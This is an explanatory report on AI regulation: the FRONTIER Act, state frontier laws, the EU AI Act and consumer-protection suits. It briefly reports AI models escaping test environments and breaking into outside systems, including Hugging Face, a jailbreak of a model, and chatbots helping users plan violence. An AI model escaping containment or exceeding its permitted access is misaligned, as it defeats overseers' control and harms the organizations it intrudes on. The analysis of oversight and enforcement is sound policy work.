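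The draft differed more from the state laws in who would oversee developers. CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement, would become something close to a regulator. It would license "independent verification organizations", outside auditors that every large developer would have to hire. Every six months, these auditors would check whether the developer had obeyed the law and whether its safety measures were adequate. The Illinois audit does not assess adequacy. CAISI's budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Commerce Department could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks, so a vague paragraph on each subject might no longer be enough to comply.

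Bullock considers this power to write rules one of the draft's main advantages. He expects auditors in Illinois to compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could prevent that by revoking lenient auditors' licenses. He also argues that the federal government will probably have to handle the most serious AI risks, and that it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months once a crisis has begun. These advantages depend on the Commerce Department doing the job well, and Bullock notes that Lutnick, who runs it, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

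The draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded startup with few customers would have had no duties at all, not even the incident reports that SB 53 requires. The draft also copied the states' list of catastrophic risks, so it probably didn't cover a person who uses a model to attack a power grid.

Its list of reportable incidents was better than the states'. It included theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt, and "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which would probably have covered the jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 a few days later.

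### Five state laws under the June clause

In return for these federal duties, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before deploying a model, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after deployment.

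The clause would have affected five state laws to very different degrees:

- **SB 53** would almost certainly have lost its main duties, since they concern how a developer tests a model and decides to release it. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the law.
- **AB 2013**, California's law on training data, would have gone too. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan named it as a target, on the ground that it burdens small and open-source developers. The federal reports would not have covered training data, so nothing would have replaced it.
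- **TRAIGA**, the Texas law, bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes. Bullock expects that the clause would have overridden its limits on development, such as the ban on building a system intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The matching limits on deployment might have survived.
- **SB 189**, Colorado's new law, is also on Bullock's list of near-certain casualties. That seems too confident, because a landlord's duties to post a notice and explain a rejection arise after deployment. Any rules aimed at the software company would have been easier to attack.
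- **SB 243**, California's chatbot law, would have been the hardest case. An app can remind a child to take a break without any change to the model. Preventing the chatbot from encouraging suicide may require retraining the model, which is development.

Lawyers disagreed about whether chatbot laws in general would be affected. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* expected no effect, while Bullock thought some laws might be invalidated. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* concluded that much would depend on how courts characterized each law.

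The disagreement comes largely from the word "specifically". The CAN-SPAM Act preempts a state law only if that law "expressly regulates" commercial email, so a court can check whether the law's text names the subject. Under that wording, a chatbot law that never mentioned training would not be preempted. But Bullock found no existing preemption statute that uses "specifically regulating", and he thinks courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice.

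The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Despite the federal ceiling on slaughterhouse rules, California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. The state argued that a sales ban applies only after slaughter. The Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", because they would have to change how they handled such animals. If sales bans were exempt from the ceiling, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that did not follow it.

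The same reasoning would limit what states could do about frontier models. If a state could not require developers to train models to refuse requests for attack software, it would have trouble banning the sale of models that lacked this training. The comparison is not exact, since the meat law's clause is broader than the June draft's. Still, a legislature could not count on saving a law aimed at development by wording it as a rule about deployment.

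### How a three-year ceiling can create a gap

Suppose Congress enacts the June draft on January 1, 2027, and a year later researchers find that new models can guide a beginner through an attack on a power grid. If New York passed a law requiring developers to test for this ability before releasing a model, the federal act would bar the state from enforcing it until January 2030, because the law would regulate development. The federal definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves out attacks led by a person, so developers would have no clear federal duty to run the tests either. The Commerce Department might be able to expand the definition by rule, but it would not have to.

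Bullock worries more about losing these future laws than about losing the existing ones. He describes the state frontier laws as a foundation and expects legislatures to pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. He therefore judged the June draft harmful on balance, even though he called its federal framework by far the best yet proposed. He would have considered the draft a reasonable trade if it had displaced only the three frontier laws.

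The time limit on preemption might have reduced the damage. Trahan's office argued that it would force Congress to stay involved, much as expiring preemption clauses in the Fair Credit Reporting Act once did. But the section establishing CAISI as a regulator would also have ended after three years. Supporters of preemption could have refused to keep the agency unless Congress also renewed preemption.

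### What the FRONTIER Act changed

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with cosponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves out the sections on schools, jobs and research and revises most of the rest.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $50 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations, with any revenue |
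| Safety framework required from | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Licensed auditor required for | The same developers | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
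| Failed safeguards | Reportable | Not listed |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting violations of federal AI law | None |
| Regulator | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Emergency suspension of a model | No provision | Commerce Secretary |
| Preemption | Laws on model development, for three years | Three subjects, with no time limit |

The bill adds "cyber weapon" to the weapons that a model might help someone develop, as listed in its definition of catastrophic risk. This small addition matters most for the power grid. The bill does not define the term, but software written to shut down a grid should qualify. Large developers would therefore have to explain in their frameworks how they test whether a model can help develop such software, even if a person would direct the attack. None of the three state laws clearly requires this.

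The bill also improves on SB 53's incident reporting. It counts theft of model weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody is hurt, so at least some of the 2026 break-ins by AI models would probably have been reportable. A small frontier developer that failed to report could be fined, which SB 53 does not provide for. However, the bill drops the June draft's wording on failed safeguards, so a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 might no longer be reportable.

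A startup with no revenue would now have some duties, but still not the main ones. Developers would have to write a framework only if they met both the revenue and spending tests. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI but had only $40 million in revenue would not have to write one or hire an auditor.

The compute threshold could also become a larger problem over time, because the Under Secretary can raise it by regulation but cannot lower it. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in efficiency, but such improvements are a reason to lower the threshold. Only Congress could extend the law to models that fall below the threshold, such as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

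### What the auditors would decide

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside review. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The very largest would also need a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months on whether their safety measures were good enough.

The bill defines good enough as a comparison. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a blackout that does $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is:

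0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

If the model is worth $2 billion a year to its users, it easily passes, even if a $1 million safeguard would remove most of the danger, because the test compares the model's total benefit with its total risk. Negligence law usually applies a stricter test, which is whether a further precaution would have been worth its cost. The Under Secretary could perhaps correct this when writing the minimum requirements for assessments. As it stands, the definition lets a developer impose more risk on the public if its product is more useful.

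An organization that finds a weakness must recommend a fix. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the organization then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The bill penalizes a developer that does not answer, but it does not clearly penalize one that says it will not act, a problem Bullock identified in the June draft. If the organization concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

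The bill protects these organizations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, many firms might refuse the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, the main penalty for careless work is losing a license.

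Much therefore depends on the licensing office, which the bill leaves weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all of its planned role to the new Under Secretary. The bill also drops the June draft's $100 million a year. It provides for fees to cover the cost of registering developers but authorizes no money for reviewing incident reports or supervising auditors.

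### The power to suspend a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, and it would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
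2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must share the evidence, justify the order and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

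Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

This procedure would have served Anthropic better in June, because Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, say what would end the restriction and give the company the evidence at a hearing. It would also have protected the public better, because the order could have applied to American users and to smaller models trained on the suspended model's outputs.

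The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent another use of export controls for the same purpose. An administration might still get around it by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology away from a foreign intelligence service.

A judge could not review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end without any ordinary judicial review. Imminent risk is also defined loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable possibility of disaster. A Secretary could argue that any such possibility is already "present", which would make the emergency power available at almost any time. A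 court might well read the term more narrowly, but Congress could avoid the question by writing a better definition.

### The preemption clause in H.R. 9925

H.R. 9925 does not contain the June clause. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. The ban has no end date. States keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for minors and control over government use of AI.

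SB 53 would still lose its main duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists it among the laws to be displaced, along with the New York and Illinois laws. California could argue that "new" obligations means only later ones, but the sponsors evidently intend to displace existing laws too. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the clause covers what developers disclose, not what their employees do.

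The bill would leave the other four state laws largely intact. AB 2013 requires disclosure, but for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. TRAIGA mainly bans AI for certain purposes, and SB 189 deals with decisions about individuals. The bill specifically protects state laws on children's use of chatbots.

The narrower clause seems to leave states more room for the strictest kind of frontier law than for the mildest. A state could not require a developer to publish a report about a dangerous model, but it could apparently forbid the model's release, because a ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rule. Developers would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal emergency procedure, and a court might agree.

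The timing could also create a temporary gap. The bill does not delay preemption, so states would presumably lose their powers on the day it became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. The licensed assessments would begin even later. For up to a year, companies that SB 53 already covers might not be legally required to have a framework.

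On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed revisions that would make the federal rules a floor, so states could keep stricter ones. H.R. 9925 as introduced still makes them a ceiling. The revisions would also add a new office in the Commerce Department, corrective orders that could deal with developers that ignore their auditors, and reports of near misses, which could restore some of the warnings lost when the July bill dropped failed safeguards.

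A federal law that set only minimum requirements would answer the main objection from supporters of state laws, because New York could still add a testing duty in 2028 if it saw the need. But companies would have less reason to want such a law, as in the long dispute over privacy legislation.

### Rival bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would give the Energy Department the main role in oversight. Developers of the most powerful models would have to take part in a federal testing program before releasing them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the department has some of the world's most capable supercomputers and long experience with national security research. The department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system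 to Congress within 360 days.

This bill would not override state laws, and it fits the power grid case well because officials could test a model before an attacker had access to it. Its weakness is that it establishes who must submit to tests before establishing which results should keep a model off the market. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has a standard, though a lenient one, but requires no government test before release.

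Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the vote against the 2025 moratorium, has proposed a much broader bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would put a duty of care on AI developers, require the largest to manage catastrophic risks, and set rules on child safety and digital replicas of people. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would displace state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Its breadth may win over legislators who care about only one of its subjects, but it also gives more industries a reason to object, as happened with Colorado's 2024 law.

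Another Senate draft, from September 2026, combines a duty of care with a power to block releases. A duty of care generally requires reasonable precautions, so it could require the cheap safeguard that the FRONTIER Act's test lets a developer skip. But companies would probably find the duty harder to plan for, because courts would decide what was reasonable, often after the harm had occurred.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers. The Commerce Committee would normally handle a bill like the FRONTIER Act, so its top Democrat's preference for a separate plan is an obstacle to that bill.

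### Supporters, critics and the next Congress

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks cross state lines and that a bipartisan law is more likely to survive changes in Congress and the White House. Obernolte's office also presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the June draft, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies,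 according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

The July bill's narrower preemption clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had objected mainly to the breadth of the preemption and now supports the bill, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but still asked for improvements.

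Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, however, criticized the continued preemption and the lack of any protected way for employees to report violations. The second criticism is hard to answer, because the bill would let members of the public report incidents in confidence but would give no remedy to an employee fired for doing so. The June draft at least protected people who reported violations of federal AI law.

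Bullock accepts many of the objections to the June draft but thinks some critics underestimate the downsides of doing nothing. He argues that without a statute, the executive branch will keep handling dangerous models case by case, as it did with Fable 5. This is a good argument for passing some federal law soon but a weaker one for preemption, since Congress could create auditors and emergency powers without taking any power from the states. The main reason to include preemption is that Obernolte and many companies might not support the bill without it.

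The House has been slow to act on any version. On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for immediate action (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

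The Congress that voters elected in November 2026 meets on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then expires. Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce theirs again and choose between the July ceiling and the November floor. The elections affect who leads the committees and which version gets a hearing, but either version would still need votes from both parties, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the President can veto whatever passes.

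New York's frontier law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets. From then on, members from three large states will have a state law in force to defend against any federal ceiling on state rules.

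## The EU AI Act as a comprehensive law

The European Union has the kind of general law that Congress has never passed for AI or privacy. Its AI Act covers most uses of AI across the economy and has applied in stages since February 2025. The act binds companies directly in all 27 member states, which leaves much less room for disputes over preemption. American companies that sell models in the EU must also follow it, because the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers wherever they are located.

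### Banned practices, high-risk uses and general-purpose models

Most of the act classifies AI by how people use it. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. It allows "high-risk" uses in fields such as hiring, education and migration, but requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots must also tell users that they are not human, and deepfakes need labels.

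None of these rules would do much about the attack on the power grid. Software that helps run an electricity network can count as high-risk, but that rule aims to stop the utility's own software from failing. The European Commission's first draft of the act, published in 2021, would have missed frontier models for the same reason as Colorado's 2024 act. According to CSIS, the EU "scrambled" to add rules for generative models during the negotiations. The final act covers frontier risks because legislators wrote a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which they could have passed as its own law.

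### Which models have the heaviest duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Almost a year later, it counted only three above the American threshold.

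The EU's lower threshold helps with an unclear case under SB 53, in which one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25. In the EU, the first company has the full duties from the start. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second generally becomes a provider only if it adds more than a third of the original computing, which here is 3 × 10^25 operations. The first company is therefore responsible for the original model, but neither company clearly has to assess the effects of the extra training.

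The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It considers factors such as test results and the number of users. Designation could cover the small developer whose chatbot helps plan the grid attack, if somebody notices the model in time. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, whereas in California only the legislature can change it.

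A provider of a model with systemic risk has four additional duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use.
3. Record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules.
4. Protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

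The second duty, to reduce the risk, differs most from the state laws. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, whereas under the EU act a regulator can argue that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risk.

### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

The act leaves many details to a Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Its safety chapter requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack category includes making attacks on critical infrastructure much easier, so it covers an attacker of modest skill who directs a model against a power grid, a case the three state laws probably leave out.

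By the time a model is released, a company that has signed the code must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

The code also sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

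| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Unlike the three state laws, the code requires a company to report the theft of a frontier model even if nobody has been hurt.

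Like the state laws, the code lets each company choose its own threshold for unacceptable risk. The AI Office can dispute that choice, but only if it understands the company's evidence well enough. The code's rules on internal responsibility are also open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) studies a single commitment, which requires companies to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk.

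### Societal risks and harms below a catastrophe

CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover "more models, more risks, and a wider set of harms" than any current US state law. The rules set no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A risk can count as systemic because of its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, as long as it can spread widely.

Suppose a popular chatbot steers tens of millions of users toward one party before an election. Nobody dies and no property is damaged, so the state frontier laws do not apply. In the EU, the developer should have assessed the model for harmful manipulation before release.

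That assessment would be difficult because researchers have no agreed way to measure such influence or separate it from ordinary persuasion. Deaths and financial losses are easier to measure. An American law on political manipulation by chatbots would also invite a First Amendment challenge. The state laws' omission of societal risks is therefore easier to defend than their omission of thefts that hurt nobody.

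### The power to withdraw a model

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

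A company that refuses a "request" under the article can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The EU procedure is more orderly than the export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026. The AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make a company's promises binding. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes separate rules that let companies see the file and answer preliminary findings in cases that may lead to a fine. The EU procedure could also be slower. Because the act does not require approval before release, attackers may have access to a dangerous model before the Commission intervenes.

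### Gaps in the European law

The Code of Practice is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not (Euronews, 2026), and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that have not signed must still meet the act's four duties and show in some other way that they comply. But only the code sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents, so Meta just has to report them "without undue delay".

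Models that a company uses only internally may be a more serious gap. The act generally applies when a provider puts a model on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the act as covering internal use and tests them against several objections, including the research exemption. The duty to reduce risks arising from a model's "development" supports reading the act this way, but a company could argue that it has no such duty for a model it never sells.

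SB 53 is clearer on this point because it expressly requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal use. The narrow state law therefore addresses the stage when a developer may first lose control of a model better than the comprehensive EU AI Act does.

The EU rules also took effect late. Duties on new models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The alarm over Mythos came during that year. Pisonero Hernández quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that access to models would become mandatory only in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By contrast, SB 53 was enforceable three months after Governor Newsom signed it.

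### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first test of the Act came almost immediately, in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organizations during testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

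Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Office asked, among other things, whether they ran models in environments the models could not break out of. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Office was also asking how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

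By December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. It was preparing investigations that could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Some lawyers doubt that the act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might still treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's broad law does not cover the same incidents that exposed the gap in SB 53.

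Even so, the Commission could use the threat of a fine to demand answers about the incidents, which is more than SB 53 offers for incidents outside its definition. The Commission may have trouble checking those answers. Shortly before the new powers began, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. An open letter described by Uuk warned that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including those about computing use.

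### Amending the act piece by piece

The EU began amending the act before all of it applied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected".

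Colorado also postponed its broad law because companies were not ready, then repealed it. The EU, by contrast, has kept its high-risk rules and set new dates for them. But European job applicants will have waited more than three years after the act entered into force for its main protections against biased hiring software.

The Omnibus also banned, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The 2024 act had not specifically banned either, so the comprehensive law needed the same kind of addition as American law. The EU's ban is narrower than Minnesota's in some ways. It covers tools made to produce this material and other systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. It expressly does not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images.

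A similar rule might work better for cyberattacks than a flat ban. A legislature could let security teams use a powerful hacking model while punishing a developer that released it without reasonable safeguards.

Because the EU added the new ban to an existing law, it already had a regulator, investigative powers and a system of fines to enforce it, whereas an American legislature often has to create these each time. The Omnibus also weakens Schwartz's argument that a general law becomes nearly impossible to amend, since the EU changed this one within two years.

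However, opening a large law to improve one part gives its opponents a chance to weaken another. The amendments softened companies' duty to train staff in using AI, which had applied since February 2025, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, claims that they rolled back nothing already in force. They left the four duties on the most powerful models intact, but a future amendment might weaken those too.

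### Whether EU duties protect Americans

Companies usually train a model once for the whole world, so some of the act's protection reaches the United States. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for attack software in order to satisfy the AI Office, the model will probably refuse them in Ohio too. Americans can also read the documents companies publish for Europe. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the act, and that Anthropic plans to offer users a tool for detecting watermarked text.

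Other protections stop at the EU's borders. The act defines making a model available as supplying it on the EU market, so a withdrawal order would not require a company to cut off American users. Companies can block users by location much more easily than by citizenship, which Anthropic had difficulty doing with Fable 5. They could also run a safety filter only for European accounts.

A company can also release a model in the United States first, or never release it in Europe. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. In such a case, Americans would use a model that the act may not cover.

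Incident reports go to European authorities, which have no general duty to warn a US state or an American utility. An employee in San Francisco can report a danger through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the authorities to whom employees can make protected disclosures. The employee would be safer if they also told California's attorney general.

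Virkkunen has said that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to happen again. According to Uuk, the EU is seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes that the new Congress will be more receptive than President Trump has been.

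## Consumer protection and injury lawsuits as a substitute for AI statutes

Some opponents of new AI statutes argue that the United States doesn't need a law like the EU AI Act because its older laws already apply to AI. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, makes a version of this argument in *The high price of regulating AI* in the Washington Examiner. He wants existing agencies to enforce consumer protection, civil rights and safety rules against companies that use AI, with narrow new laws for specific harms. For most companies he would rely on "outcome-based enforcement under long-standing laws", which punishes companies for the harm they cause and lets them decide how to avoid causing it.

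General laws have advantages over the frontier statutes. Negligence law has no compute threshold or revenue test, so a startup with a small model owes the same duty of reasonable care as OpenAI. It also isn't limited to a list of catastrophic risks. A court could hold a developer liable for an attack on the power grid even if a person had directed the model, which SB 53 probably doesn't cover. General laws would also probably survive federal preemption, since the main proposals exempt them. If courts held that developers must take reasonable care to protect strangers from such attacks, there would strictly speaking be no coverage gap, because somebody would have a duty to prevent them.

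Laye himself still wants the few companies that train the largest models to publish safety protocols, report incidents promptly and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 requires much the same.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission could apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which it used against Flo and other companies over privacy, to frontier AI. It might bring a deception case against a developer that advertised a model as thoroughly tested when its staff had skipped the tests. It could also bring an unfairness case, which would not require a false statement.

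The unfairness test covers likely injuries as well as actual ones, so the FTC could act before a blackout. The agency must also weigh a practice's benefits against its harm, so the result would depend largely on how it defined the practice. The benefits of selling a popular model might outweigh a small risk of a blackout, but the benefits of skipping a cheap safety test probably would not. The FTC can ask a federal court to stop a company that is breaking the law or about to break it, but generally cannot fine a first offender.

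Every state has a similar consumer protection law. The attorney general enforces it and can often seek fines for a first violation, and many states also let consumers sue. California's Unfair Competition Law is especially broad because it bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a plaintiff can base a claim on the breach of almost any other law. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or get their own money back, but not damages.

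### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the injury. Product liability focuses on defects in the product, and in many states a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, such as one with a classifier that blocks requests for attack software.

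Courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than as a product, so how well product liability fits AI is still unclear. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. That was an early ruling, and other courts do not have to follow it.

In one of dozens of private lawsuits against OpenAI, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. OpenAI has raised a free-speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The case resembles the grid attack more closely than the suicide cases do, because a person allegedly killed others with a model's help. A broad ruling for OpenAI could make it much harder to sue a developer whose model explained how to shut down a power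 station.

### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency began investigating that summer and was looking for possible consumer protection violations. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The marketing materials could matter most, because a deception case depends on what a company told its customers.

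The FTC went further on October 26 by demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies have received similar demands. The agency does not appear to have formally accused either company of breaking the law, so it has not yet asked a court for any remedy.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. In early October the group announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. Congress has passed no statute requiring this, so the FTC's power to demand documents is one of the administration's firmer tools.

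### Eight states against OpenAI

On the same day as the FTC's demands, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. They accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced users' delusions and helped some users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

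The suits are mainly about children and vulnerable adults, but they also address hacking. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents". Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* lists five counts in Arizona's complaint. In the last, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting break-ins from consumers. Arkansas added claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design.

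The Arizona count is good evidence for Laye's argument. SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, yet Arizona, which has no frontier law, found a way to sue over such incidents within three months. But the claim fits these incidents awkwardly because it is about misleading ChatGPT's customers in Arizona, and the more obvious victims were the companies whose systems the models entered.

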